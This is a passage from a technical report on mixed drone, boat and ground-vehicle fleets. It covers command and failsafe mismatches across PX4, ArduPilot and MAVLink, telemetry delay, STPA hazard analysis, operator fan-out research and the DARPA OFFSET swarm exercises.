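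Other problems arise because the common format has no field for a vehicle's limits. The boat software gives a range of 1 to 20 metres for the loiter radius. In *LOIT_RADIUS parameter* (rtcsl), a developer asked whether the boat would ignore an order for 50 metres or reduce it to 20, because the published range did not make this clear. An orchestrator that assumed 50 metres would plan the other vehicles' routes around the wrong circle.

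Conversely, the common format sometimes has a field that the vehicle ignores. PX4's fixed-wing software follows the centre, radius and direction in an orbit command but ignores the number of orbits. If an orchestrator orders three orbits and then sends a second aircraft to the same place, the first may still be circling there.

Wind limits matter especially for "hold", because a drone that cannot make headway against the wind cannot stay in place. At a show in Melbourne in July 2023, the wind at times reached double the drones' limit of 8 metres a second. The pilot ordered a hold after the drones began to drift out of formation, and 427 of the 500 fell into the harbour, according to DroneXL (2025). The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) stresses that operators need to know what data their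 system can give them. A common display with a "hold" button that looks the same in any wind would make that harder.

### "Accepted" does not mean "done"

In MAVLink, a vehicle's reply of "accepted" means that the command is valid and the vehicle will try to carry it out. PX4's internal message definition is supposed to follow MAVLink's, yet it describes the same result as "Command ACCEPTED and EXECUTED". A programmer who relied on that description could build a display that shows a command as complete before the vehicle has moved.

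*PX4 command ACK and mission-completion mismatches in MAVLink handling* describes a simulation running PX4 1.14 in which the user ordered a flying quadcopter to a point outside its geofence. One part of the software returned "accepted" and switched the quadcopter to its holding mode. Another part then rejected the destination and logged a warning, but the response to the command remained "accepted".

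On the coast, this could happen when the operator sends a quadcopter out of the helicopter's way to a point just outside the geofence. The screen shows "accepted", but the geofence, working as designed, stops the quadcopter in the helicopter's path.

The same user ran a mission with gripper and winch steps, but no program was running that could operate either device. PX4 marked both steps as complete after a timeout and continued to the next waypoint. A drone sent to drop a lifebuoy could therefore fly home still carrying it, with the mission marked as finished. These results come from one user's test of one version, but the user traces each result to the lines of source code responsible.

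### When the vehicle overrules the layer

Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from obedience, because a vehicle may be right not to carry out an order. They also describe what can happen when people do not notice that a protection has taken effect, using the example of a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. To prevent the use of reverse thrust in the air, its software blocked it until switches detected weight on the wheels. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not activate. The pilots assumed that the thrust reversers had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and eventually hit an embankment.

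An orchestrator could similarly work against PX4's automatic protections, which PX4 calls failsafes. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, most failsafes first put the vehicle into hold for a set time so that the user can notice the problem and, if necessary, override the failsafe by switching modes. An orchestrator programmed to answer any unexpected hold with "resume search" might cancel the failsafe during that pause, using an override meant for a person who has looked at the problem.

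Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* extends STPA to combinations of orders from several controllers, including gaps and overlaps in their authority. On the coast, a gap exists if the orchestrator's designers leave collision avoidance to the boats while the boats' maker relies on the operator for it. Authority overlaps if the orchestrator and the operator can both send a boat to a new waypoint without seeing each other's orders.

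A safeguard that protects one vehicle can endanger its neighbours. If two boats travel in line and the first stops for an obstacle, the second may hit it from behind. A quadcopter that climbs before returning home could climb into the helicopter's path. Home may also have moved since take-off. In *Failsafe hover option*, a user who flies a drone from a boat wants it to hover when the radio fails, because landing would put it in the water and the boat may have travelled a long way.

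### When the whole fleet loses its link

Suppose the coastal fleet also had a fixed-wing aircraft, with PX4 on the quadcopters and ArduPilot on everything else. ArduPilot's *Failsafes* covers ground vehicles and boats, and its *CIRCLE Mode* describes a first response for fixed-wing aircraft. The following description is based on both documents and PX4's documentation.

| Vehicle | Possible response to a lost link | Possible effect on the others |
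|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Carry on, hover, return, land or stop its motors | Both quadcopters return to the same launch area at once |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Begin with a wide circle that does not hold position | The wind carries it into a quadcopter's search area |
| Ground vehicle | Carry on, return directly, retrace its path or stop | It blocks the track |
| Boat | The same settings, but "hold" turns the motors off | It drifts across the other boat's route |

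If the shared ground station crashes, all of these responses can begin within seconds of each other. A maker can test its own vehicle's response thoroughly without seeing this combination, so whoever assembles the fleet has to choose settings that work together, such as different return heights for the two quadcopters.

The effect of these settings also depends on earlier orders. By default, ArduPilot's software for ground vehicles and boats ignores failsafes while a vehicle is in Hold. So if the operator puts a boat in Hold and the link then fails, the boat drifts with its motors off, even if its owner has set it to return home. The lost-link failsafe also stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected.

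PX4's lost-link failsafe triggers only when the connection to the last ground station fails, so a technician's laptop that is still connected could prevent it from triggering after the fleet's control station crashes. PX4 also has an option for people who operate several drones from one station. With it on, a drone that loses manual control while someone is flying it by hand switches to hold without raising a failsafe alarm. The operator avoids a burst of alarms but also loses a sign that something has gone wrong.

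Vehicles differ even in what they do when they reach home. According to ArduPilot's *Smart RTL Mode*, a land vehicle stops at its destination after retracing its path, while a boat loiters or circles there. Anyone waiting to lift the boat out of the water has to expect it to move.

Differences between vehicles can also protect a fleet. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (Joshi, Chu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fault or environmental change that affects one vehicle in an identical fleet is likely to affect them all in the same way. If the vehicles run different autopilots, a bug in one autopilot is less likely to stop the whole fleet, but this does not protect against a bug in the shared layer.

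### What two seconds of delay can do

A boat moving at 30 knots covers about 15.4 metres a second. If its telemetry is two seconds old when it reaches the screen, the boat is already about 31 metres from where the map shows it. If the operator's order to slow down then takes two seconds to arrive, the boat travels another 31 metres before it starts to slow.

For two vehicles heading towards each other, the closing distance is

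(*v*₁ + *v*₂) × (*t*data + *t*order) + *s*₁ + *s*₂

where *v* is each vehicle's speed, *t*data is the age of the telemetry, *t*order is the time an order takes to arrive, and *s* is each vehicle's stopping distance. Two boats at 30 knots with two seconds of delay in each direction use up about 123 metres before either begins to slow. The operator's thinking time adds to this.

Detecting a lost link also takes time. By default, ArduPilot treats the link as lost after five seconds without a signal from the ground station, and a boat at 30 knots covers 77 metres in that time.

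An adapter can make an old position look current on the display. It might label the position with the time it arrived instead of the time the vehicle measured it, or keep repeating the last known position so that the C2 system receives a steady stream. The adapter should therefore pass on the original measurement time, and the display should show when a position is too old to rely on.

Decisions can go out of date too. Johnson and colleagues describe a plan that was not urgent when the software proposed it but became urgent while it waited for the operator, who received no alert. In another of their scenarios, the software revises its plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing one version before the next appears. A plan may also become unsuitable between approval and execution. On the coast, a route along the track behind the dunes might be safe when the operator approves it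 but under water by the time the ground vehicle sets off.

### What an update can change

An adapter that works today may stop working after a maker updates a vehicle's software. Some changes, such as a renamed parameter, are easy to detect. The minimum height for a fixed-wing hold is MIS_LTRMIN_ALT in PX4's *Hold Mode* for version 1.12 and NAV_MIN_LTR_ALT in PX4's *Hold Mode (Fixed Wing)* for version 1.14. An adapter that tries to set the old name should get an error or no confirmation, which a programmer who checks for it will notice.

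A change is more dangerous when a setting keeps its old name but does something different. Before version 4.4 of ArduPilot's software for ground vehicles and boats, the setting FS_TIMEOUT determined how long a vehicle waited after losing contact with its ground station. Later versions use FS_GCS_TIMEOUT for that and keep FS_TIMEOUT for the handheld radio transmitter. An adapter written for the earlier versions could still set FS_TIMEOUT, but this would no longer change how long the vehicle waits for the ground station.

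An update can also change behaviour even if the messages stay the same. The version 1.12 page of PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* describes lost-link protection that triggers when the vehicle is flying a mission. The version 1.14 page omits that condition. If this reflects a change in the software, an adapter that deliberately pauses its messages while a quadcopter hovers could trigger a return after the update.

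The owner of a mixed fleet can reduce this risk by recording which software versions it has tested together and repeating the tests before installing a new one, though this delays security fixes.

### Remedies and their limits

A capability declaration describes what a vehicle can do, in a form the layer can use. NATO's vehicle-specific module already reports which fields and values it supports, but a useful declaration for "hold" would also describe the behaviour. For one of the boats, it might state that the boat stays within 20 metres, may restart its motors without warning and cannot hold in a current above a given speed. The orchestrator could then avoid giving the boat tasks it cannot perform. But declarations can be wrong. In the PX4 simulator report, the software's documentation listed winch support, but the payload program had no code to operate a winch.

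Displays can help by showing "commanded", "accepted" and "observed" as separate states. "Observed" needs a test that software can apply to telemetry, such as whether a quadcopter has stayed within three metres of the chosen point for five seconds. A reply in *False-success MAVLINK ACK in SOLO button command handling* recommends a similar check to a programmer, because ArduPilot returns "accepted" for one group of button commands whether or not the vehicle's state changes. But "observed" depends on telemetry, so it would not catch the height error on the dune. Showing separate states also gives the operator more to read.

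An order can carry a time limit, so that a vehicle discards it if it arrives too late. MAVLink senders repeat a command when they receive no acknowledgement, so late arrivals are a realistic concern. The sender and the vehicle need clocks that agree, and designers have to decide what happens when an order expires during execution. For example, if a quadcopter automatically resumes its search at the end of a timed hold, a delayed helicopter could still be in its way.

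An independent stop function lets the operator command a vehicle when the layer has failed. It should use a separate radio path, because a button on the common display would fail along with the layer. Cutting the motors is the wrong way to stop a quadcopter in the air. PX4's kill switch lets the operator restart the motors by reversing the switch within five seconds, but a fall from 50 metres takes little more than three. A separate "land" or "return" command would usually be safer for the quadcopters, and the boats might need a command that keeps them clear of rocks.

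Each of these remedies adds orders or reports that can also go wrong, so Johnson and colleagues call for a new analysis after every design change.

### Why STPA gives no accident rate

Leveson and Thomas argue that failure probabilities suit random events, and that software and people do not fail at random. An adapter that translates "hold" as "motors off" will do so every time. How often this causes harm depends on how often operators tell boats to hold near rocks in a strong current, and no diagram of the control system can show how often they do.

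Johnson and colleagues identified 130 scenarios, which led to 65 design recommendations and 64 open questions. Such counts depend partly on how finely the analysts divide the system, and they don't measure how often the hazards occur. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) found 318 unsafe control actions in the operation of electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, and ranked 110 of them as high priority using expert judgement and simulation. The ranking helps engineers decide what to fix first, but it still rests on estimates.

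A long list may also be incomplete. Kopeikin applied the extended method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Leveson and Thomas report that in all the comparisons they cite, STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and many more. They advocate the method, though, and finding more scenarios does not show how many accidents it prevents.

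To estimate how often these hazards occur, a fleet's owner would need records of how many orders vehicles refused, changed or carried out late, and of the total orders and hours of operation.

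## How many vehicles one person can supervise, in models and simulators

A vehicle can carry out every order correctly and still be damaged if nobody checks on it for too long. The quadcopter that holds for the rescue helicopter needs someone to send it on afterwards, or to notice that its battery is running down. An operator can watch one vehicle continuously, but with five, most are unattended at any moment.

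Researchers have used a simple formula and simulator experiments to estimate how many vehicles one person can supervise. The experiments tend to give lower estimates than the formula.

### Fan-out from two measured times

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that drives in the direction its user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The longer the user ignores it, the less progress it makes on average. Neglect time (NT) is how long the user can ignore the robot before its progress falls below a chosen minimum, and interaction time (IT) is how long the user then takes to get it going again.

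Each vehicle therefore needs IT seconds of attention in every cycle of IT + NT seconds, which takes up a share IT/(IT + NT) of the operator's time. With identical vehicles, the operator runs out of time when the number of vehicles multiplied by this share reaches 1. That number is the fan-out (FO):

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a quadcopter can search for 50 seconds before it needs attention, and each intervention takes 10 seconds. Then the fan-out (FO) is 50/10 + 1 = 6. The operator spends 10 seconds on each of six quadcopters in turn and gets back to the first exactly when it needs attention again.

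*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) applies the same reasoning to neglect time, the time a robot's autonomy frees for its operator to spend on other robots. Neither neglect time nor interaction time is fixed for a given vehicle. Olsen and Goodrich found that users who do not trust a robot step in before it needs them, which shortens the measured neglect time. They also expect interaction to take more effort as the fleet grows, because the operator has to remember what each robot is doing and can do. A fan-out calculated from trials with one vehicle will therefore probably be too high.

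The result also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A quadcopter that has finished its search box and hovers is no longer useful, but it stays safe until its battery runs low. A boat may be making good progress on its task even when it is 20 seconds from hitting rocks. Olsen and Goodrich set their threshold by progress on the task, so their fan-out measures how many robots one person can keep productive, which may differ from the number they can keep safe.

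### Waiting lowers the number

Vehicles do not take turns neatly. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for help (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each quadcopter waits 10 seconds on average, the fan-out falls from 6 to 50/(10 + 10) + 1 = 3.5. Cummings and Mitchell present this result as an upper limit, so an operator in this position should supervise at most three quadcopters.

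A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the operator works out what to do, but Cummings and Mitchell count that delay as part of the interaction time.

The queue gets longer as the fleet grows, so WT depends on the number of vehicles that the formula is supposed to predict. Standard queueing theory can estimate this effect. Suppose the averages stay at 50 and 10 seconds, but both times vary randomly with exponential distributions. With six quadcopters, the operator is busy 81 per cent of the time and each quadcopter waits about 14 seconds. With four, the wait is about 6.5 seconds. Putting 6.5 seconds into the formula gives a fan-out of 4.0, which matches the fleet size used to calculate that wait. This still assumes that the operator notices every request immediately.

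### The workload on the coast

A mixed fleet has no single neglect time or interaction time, but the shares of the operator's time can be added up:

busy time = sum of IT/(IT + NT) over all vehicles

The times in this table are illustrative.

| Vehicle | IT | NT | Share for each | Number | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 10 s | 50 s | 16.7% | 2 | 33.3% |
| Boat | 20 s | 180 s | 10% | 2 | 20% |
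| Ground vehicle | 30 s | 90 s | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| Whole fleet | | | | 5 | 78.3% |

The operator is busy about 78 per cent of the time, which leaves 13 seconds in each minute to answer the radio, look at the whole map and spot trouble. By this calculation the operator can manage the fleet and could just about handle a third quadcopter, which would raise the busy time to 95 per cent.

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain as evidence that one operator can supervise up to 12 vehicles. In the experiment, 42 US Navy personnel used a simulator to redirect missiles in flight to urgent new targets while doing other tasks of varying difficulty. They managed 8, 12 or 16 highly autonomous missiles at a time. With 16, their performance on three measures and their situational awareness fell significantly. Air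 traffic controllers show a similar decline, performing worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

The missile results also supported a threshold of 70 per cent busy time, beyond which performance drops markedly. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies for the same figure. The coastal fleet puts its operator above this threshold. Removing one quadcopter would reduce the load to 62 per cent, and giving the ground vehicle to a colleague would reduce it to 53 per cent.

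The threshold comes from a few kinds of task, and an operator at 69 per cent is not necessarily safe. The threshold is more useful as a warning that a roster which fills all of an operator's time on paper already assigns too much work.

### When all five need help at once

Average busy time assumes that requests for help are spread out. Suppose fog rolls in and every vehicle needs a new route at once. The operator deals with the two quadcopters, then the ground vehicle, then the boats. The first boat waits 10 + 10 + 30 = 50 seconds. The second waits another 20 seconds, and in those 70 seconds at 30 knots it travels about 1,080 metres on a route that may no longer be safe.

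The order in which the operator responds to the vehicles makes a large difference. If the operator starts with the boats, the second boat waits only 20 seconds and travels about 310 metres. Meanwhile, the quadcopters can hover and the ground vehicle can stop, if their software does this automatically. A display that lists requests in order of arrival, or puts the loudest alarm at the top, could easily lead the operator to leave the boats until last.

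Besides fog, a jammed satellite-navigation signal or a crash of the shared ground station could affect the whole fleet at once, much as a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's driverless taxis waiting for remote help.

The 70-second wait depends only on interaction times, so vehicles that could each run for an hour without attention would still form the same queue when the fog came in.

### Five, ten and fifteen drones

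The *FleetScape* experiment (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared the formula with what pilots noticed. Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, wore a headset that showed a miniature three-dimensional city with the drones flying over it. The simulated drones inspected five buildings on their own. The pilots launched them after charging, changed their routes and took manual control when satellite navigation failed or a collision threatened. Each pilot did this for seven minutes with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order.

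Xu and colleagues paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. These questions measured situation awareness, which is noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
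| Workload, as pilots rated it (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Before the main experiment, Xu and colleagues used trial sessions to estimate fan-out, the number of drones one pilot can supervise. A drone needed help about every 263 seconds and each intervention took about 25 seconds on average, which gave a fan-out of 10.6. By this estimate pilots had enough time for 10 drones, but their awareness of drone status was already about a quarter lower with 10 than with five.

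This was hard to detect from the inspection results. Each drone inspected nearly as many points in a fleet of ten as in a fleet of five, so a manager who looked only at output would have considered the larger fleet a success.

The drop in output at 15 drones is harder to interpret. At 32.1 points each, the drones covered about 480 of the 532 points on the buildings, so they may have been running out of work. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation and warn that it can look like a limit on the operator.

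Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, and their scores varied widely. Xu and colleagues regard five to ten vehicles as the practical range and 10.6 as an upper bound. Most of the professional pilots thought five was realistic for real flights. One said ten would be pushing it and "15 I only do in a simulator".

### Fifteen aircraft or fewer than three

How many vehicles a person can handle depends heavily on the task. Porat and colleagues tested this with experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. Five of them began by monitoring the health of five aircraft, comparing 13 readings for each with a paper checklist. Each check took five minutes, and the operators could not imagine adding a sixth aircraft.

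Porat and colleagues then improved the display in stages. Once software flagged abnormal readings and showed all the aircraft together, operators spotted most faults within about five seconds. With a map showing one status icon for each aircraft, operators could supervise 15 to 17 aircraft.

A further change added graphs of each reading over time. Operators then usually found the source of a fault in under five minutes, compared with an average of 13 before. But they managed at most ten aircraft, because they spent more time investigating. A limit of 15 therefore applies to noticing faults, and a person who also has to find the cause can supervise fewer.

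Controlling the aircraft's missions was much harder. In another experiment, ten operators each used three aircraft to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended. The operators were experienced and the aircraft flew themselves, so the difficulty was in following three largely unrelated video feeds. The coastal operator, with five vehicles in different places, could have similar difficulty.

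Extra tools helped somewhat. With software that could repeat a camera path or link one aircraft to another, one person could run three aircraft watching the same building, but some operators given four ignored the fourth.

The apparent limit also depends on what is measured. Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, compared manual control with automated cooperation for 4, 8 and 16 simulated munitions. The number of munitions made no difference to the share of targets hit, but under manual control, finding the targets became less efficient with more munitions.

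*Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, describes how to measure the number of robots one person can operate. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that adding robots beyond about eight brought little further benefit in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task, and that they suspected this figure depended strongly on the task. Buyers should therefore be wary of any single number for how many vehicles an operator can control.

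### Vehicles that wait because nobody has noticed

In an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, twelve people, most of them student officers or serving military personnel, each supervised four identical simulated aircraft that attacked air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. Most of the waiting measured in the experiment was not caused by queues.

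A vehicle's wait in the queue averaged 35 seconds. Waiting caused by lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds and made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Some operators forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling over its target. Others failed to redirect an aircraft that was flying into a dangerous area.

Cummings and Mitchell counted this kind of waiting only when the operator was doing nothing else, so a calculation based on busy time would treat those minutes as spare capacity. When they put the measured waits into their formula, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the operator's software.

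Switching between vehicles also takes time, because the operator has to recall where the next vehicle is and what it was doing. Porat and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people who switched between tasks responded more slowly and less accurately than people who did one kind of task. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this delay separately, because their software recorded mouse clicks and could not detect when an operator had recalled the vehicle's situation.

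Even a short switching delay matters to a busy operator. If switching added five seconds to each intervention on the coast, the operator's busy time would rise from 78 to 99 per cent. The quadcopters would account for most of the increase because they need attention most often.

### When advice becomes a distraction

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice without checking it properly. Software that helps an operator manage a large fleet creates more opportunities for it, because the operator has less time to check each suggestion.

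Advice can also take attention away from the vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell tested four versions of their planning software, with three people using each:

- The simplest version showed the schedule as a table.
- Another version showed it as a coloured timeline.
- The advisory version also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and recommended changes.
- The most automated version armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

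People who used the advisory version fixated on removing future bottlenecks. Following a recommendation sometimes created a new bottleneck elsewhere, so they often had more to fix. They lost track of what the aircraft were doing, and long queues built up late in the harder session. With only three people per version, the comparison is weak evidence about which design is best, but it shows a plausible way for software intended to help to make supervision worse.

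Porat and colleagues describe an experiment with a mixed fleet in which software proposed new plans at different rates. Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and worsened overall performance. In a coastal search, an orchestrator could have the same effect by constantly offering a slightly better search pattern. The obvious remedy is to hold back proposals that bring only a small improvement, but someone then has to decide how large an improvement justifies an interruption.

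In another experiment that Porat and colleagues summarise, operators did better when the software waited for their consent than they did with manual control or when the software acted unless they objected. However, waiting for consent takes time, which a boat near the rocks may not have.

### Whether it matters that the vehicles differ

Most of these experiments used identical vehicles. Adding up the share of the operator's time that each vehicle needs allows for different neglect and interaction times, but it assumes that a minute spent on a boat is no more tiring or confusing than a minute spent on a quadcopter.

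In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), eighteen students and researchers monitored a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated drone, one at a time, while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone than with the ground vehicle.

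The drone had 14 neighbours on three levels and the ground vehicle had 8 on one, so the drone's busier scene may explain much of the result. The participants also only watched and reported. Still, the experiment suggests that five aircraft may be harder to monitor than five ground vehicles, even if both groups need help equally often.

Wang and colleagues also tested a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was. Used alone or with the screens, it improved participants' ratings of their own awareness without adding to their workload. A vest could help an operator whose screens are already full, but participants did not have to work out which of several vehicles a vibration referred to.

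Ground vehicles can be the more demanding type to control. Porat and colleagues had operators steer one ground robot along a border fence at seven kilometres an hour while looking for hazards. Pairs sharing the job spotted hazards on the fence in 3 seconds on average and missed 2 per cent, while people working alone took 9 seconds and missed 5 per cent. The robot had little autonomy, so the result is more relevant to taking over a ground vehicle by hand than to supervising one.

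Vehicles with different degrees of autonomy are also harder to supervise together. Porat and colleagues report an experiment in which operators did better when two closely related tasks had the same level of automation, because they were less likely to lose track of what the software was handling. Mixed fleets often lack this consistency. For example, the quadcopters may avoid obstacles by themselves while the operator has to steer the boats around them.

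In *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme, Mekdeci and colleagues (2008) built a computer model of one operator supervising a mixed fleet. The model simulates requests for help event by event, and researchers can change the mix of vehicles or how the operator divides attention between them. The team checked the model against an experiment with people, then used it to predict performance with other mixes.

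Unlike a sum of averages, this approach can represent the fog example. A buyer could use such a model to rule out bad combinations cheaply before anyone builds an adapter, but would need trials with people to confirm the good ones.

*GURU* (2026) reports that one person supervised a much larger mixed fleet, of 100 robots, in the OFFSET exercises run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but that the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

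### More autonomy, and rarer but harder interventions

Better vehicles could ease these limits. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, cite studies in which enough automation and good decision support could let one operator supervise several vehicles, reversing the usual ratio of several operators to one vehicle. In the formula, more autonomy means a longer neglect time, the period a vehicle can run without attention. If that time doubled for every vehicle on the coast, the operator's busy time would fall from 78 to 43 per cent.

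*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) argues that sending a single command to many robots also raises the fan-out, because it cuts the interaction time per robot. If one order could always serve both quadcopters, the coastal operator's load would drop to 62 per cent. This saving would be harder to get with a boat and a quadcopter, which may carry out the same order differently.

Olsen and Goodrich warn that a longer neglect time does not necessarily reduce the operator's work. They imagine a robot that can operate alone for a long time but needs its instructions written in formal logic. Writing those instructions could take more time than the autonomy saves.

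Better software handles the easy cases, such as steering around a tree, so the interventions left to the operator may also be the difficult ones that the software could not solve. The operator may have to deal with one after an hour of watching uneventful screens. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports that people can be slower or less accurate when they take over from failed automation than when they have done the task by hand throughout. It cites a meta-analysis that found more automation reduced workload and improved routine performance but worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure.

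If neglect times on the coast double but the remaining problems take twice as long to solve, the operator is again busy 78 per cent of the time. In fog, the second boat would wait 140 seconds instead of 70 and travel more than two kilometres in that time.

Autonomy lets one person run more vehicles on an ordinary day, but operators can still fail to notice when something needs their attention. In Cummings and Mitchell's tests, these failures reduced predicted capacity by 36 per cent even with the most automated software, which had the smallest loss. A demonstration in which little goes wrong will therefore greatly understate this loss.

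A more promising use of autonomy is to make waiting safe. A boat that slows down when it has lost its plan, and keeps clear of rocks while it waits, may need help just as often, but a 70-second wait is much less dangerous. At 10 knots it would cover 360 metres in that time instead of 1,080. Olsen and Goodrich treat slowing a robot as a rather poor way to lengthen neglect time, since the robot gets less done, but the added safety is often worth the lost work.

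Adding people instead creates other problems. Porat and colleagues compared one operator who had the extra software tools with a team of three people, with three aircraft in each case. The team missed 1 per cent of the vehicles entering or leaving the building, and the single operator missed 3 per cent. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the task, compared with three and a half. A second operator on the coast would be of little help in fog unless the two had already agreed who would handle the boats.

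### What simulators leave out

Some omissions make a simulator too easy. Xu and colleagues list radio delays, poor video, gusts and changing light, which they expect to lengthen interaction times and shorten neglect times in real flights. Pilots may also feel less at risk when a crash has no real consequences. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, has said that communication delays or a stressed remote operator could put lives at risk, according to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026).

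The sessions are short and eventful. The pilots in *FleetScape* worked for seven minutes at a time. Cummings and Mitchell ran their simulation several times faster than real life to fit an attack that would take hours into 30 minutes. Their participants had something to replan every few minutes and knew to expect problems. Such experiments show how people cope with overload, but not how well someone reacts to the only fault in an eight-hour shift. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom can reduce situation awareness, as a heavy workload can.

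Other features may make simulators too hard. Cummings and Mitchell trained their participants for no more than two hours, and none had flown drones operationally. A crew that has worked with the same fleet for a year would know how it behaves and might well manage more vehicles. In Porat and colleagues' study, experienced operators gave up on three aircraft, which suggests that practice alone is not enough, but they were also using a new screen layout.

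A simulated vehicle also usually behaves as its designer says it does. In *FleetScape*, the drones that the pilot was not steering used one set of rules to resolve route conflicts and to hold position or return home after a fault. No adapter misread a height, and no boat switched off its motors when ordered to hold. The operator of a real mixed fleet needs some time to check whether a vehicle has interpreted an order correctly, and none of the fan-out figures includes that time.

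Researchers could connect operators to the software that real vehicles run. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes a search-and-rescue simulator built around ArduPilot and MAVLink that records what the operator looks at, decides and orders. The simulator has only one aircraft and one ground vehicle so far, and there are no results yet on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

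## What field exercises with mixed fleets have shown

DARPA's OFFSET programme aimed to let one person direct a large mixed group of small air and ground robots through a mock town. During the programme, vehicles ran down their batteries, lost their radio links and sometimes crashed. Teams led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman built rival systems and brought them to the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in Tennessee, in November 2021.

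### One commander and about a hundred robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the Raytheon team's conclusion that one person can. The team used one type of wheeled rover and four types of small drone, which cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the town.

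The commander gave orders by choosing a "tactic", such as inspecting the outside of a building. A program called the dispatcher translated the tactic into instructions for individual vehicles, which then planned their own routes. The commander could name the vehicles or let the dispatcher pick nearby ones with the right camera, so the dispatcher worked as both adapter and orchestrator. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compared the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

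The team could run its own software on a companion computer in every vehicle, which made the fleet easier to unify than one in which each maker supplies closed control software.

Some of the hundred robots were simulated. On 16 November, when DARPA had invited visitors, the team set out 91 real vehicles, 10 on the ground and 81 in the air. The commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the number deployed reached 103, so at least 12 of those were simulated. This total includes every vehicle that set off at some point, and the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so fewer were probably moving at any one time. Two days later the team put 140 real vehicles in the launch area, but by then two commanders were sharing the work.

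Sending 74 real robots into a town in 35 minutes from one headset is still far beyond what most simulator studies would predict.

### Workload from heartbeat and voice

During the shifts, the commander wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A meter measured the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these readings into scores for mental, physical, listening and speaking effort. Adams and colleagues combined these scores with one for visual effort to estimate overall workload every five seconds. They counted an estimate of 60 or more out of 100 as overload.

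The researchers could not measure the visual score because an eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so they used an average from a model of one person supervising a single large drone. This is a serious gap because a commander in a headset works mainly by looking. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values drawn around the average of the good ones.

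Stress probably raised some estimates. On the visitors' day, the physical score passed 60 at times when, according to Adams and colleagues, the commander was not moving enough to justify it. The estimates could therefore be too high or too low.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range, or about 31 minutes in 17 hours. The published figure of 3.2 per cent seems to come from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. The share varied widely between sessions.

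| Session, November 2021 | Vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, one hour in a hotel conference room | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11th, three other hotel sessions | 17 to 93 simulated | 0.4% |
| 16th, first 35 minutes, with visitors | 91 real | 16.2% |
| 16th, rest of the shift | 91 real, 30 simulated | 4.7% |
| 17th, midday, with network failures | Changed repeatedly | 6.1% |
| Six other field shifts | 27 to 140 real, most with simulated vehicles added | 1.3% |

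The visitors' day was hard because the plan was to launch all the vehicles at once. Drones blocked each other's paths over the launch area. The commander usually waited for the vehicles to resolve such conflicts themselves, but this time stepped in to clear the blockages.

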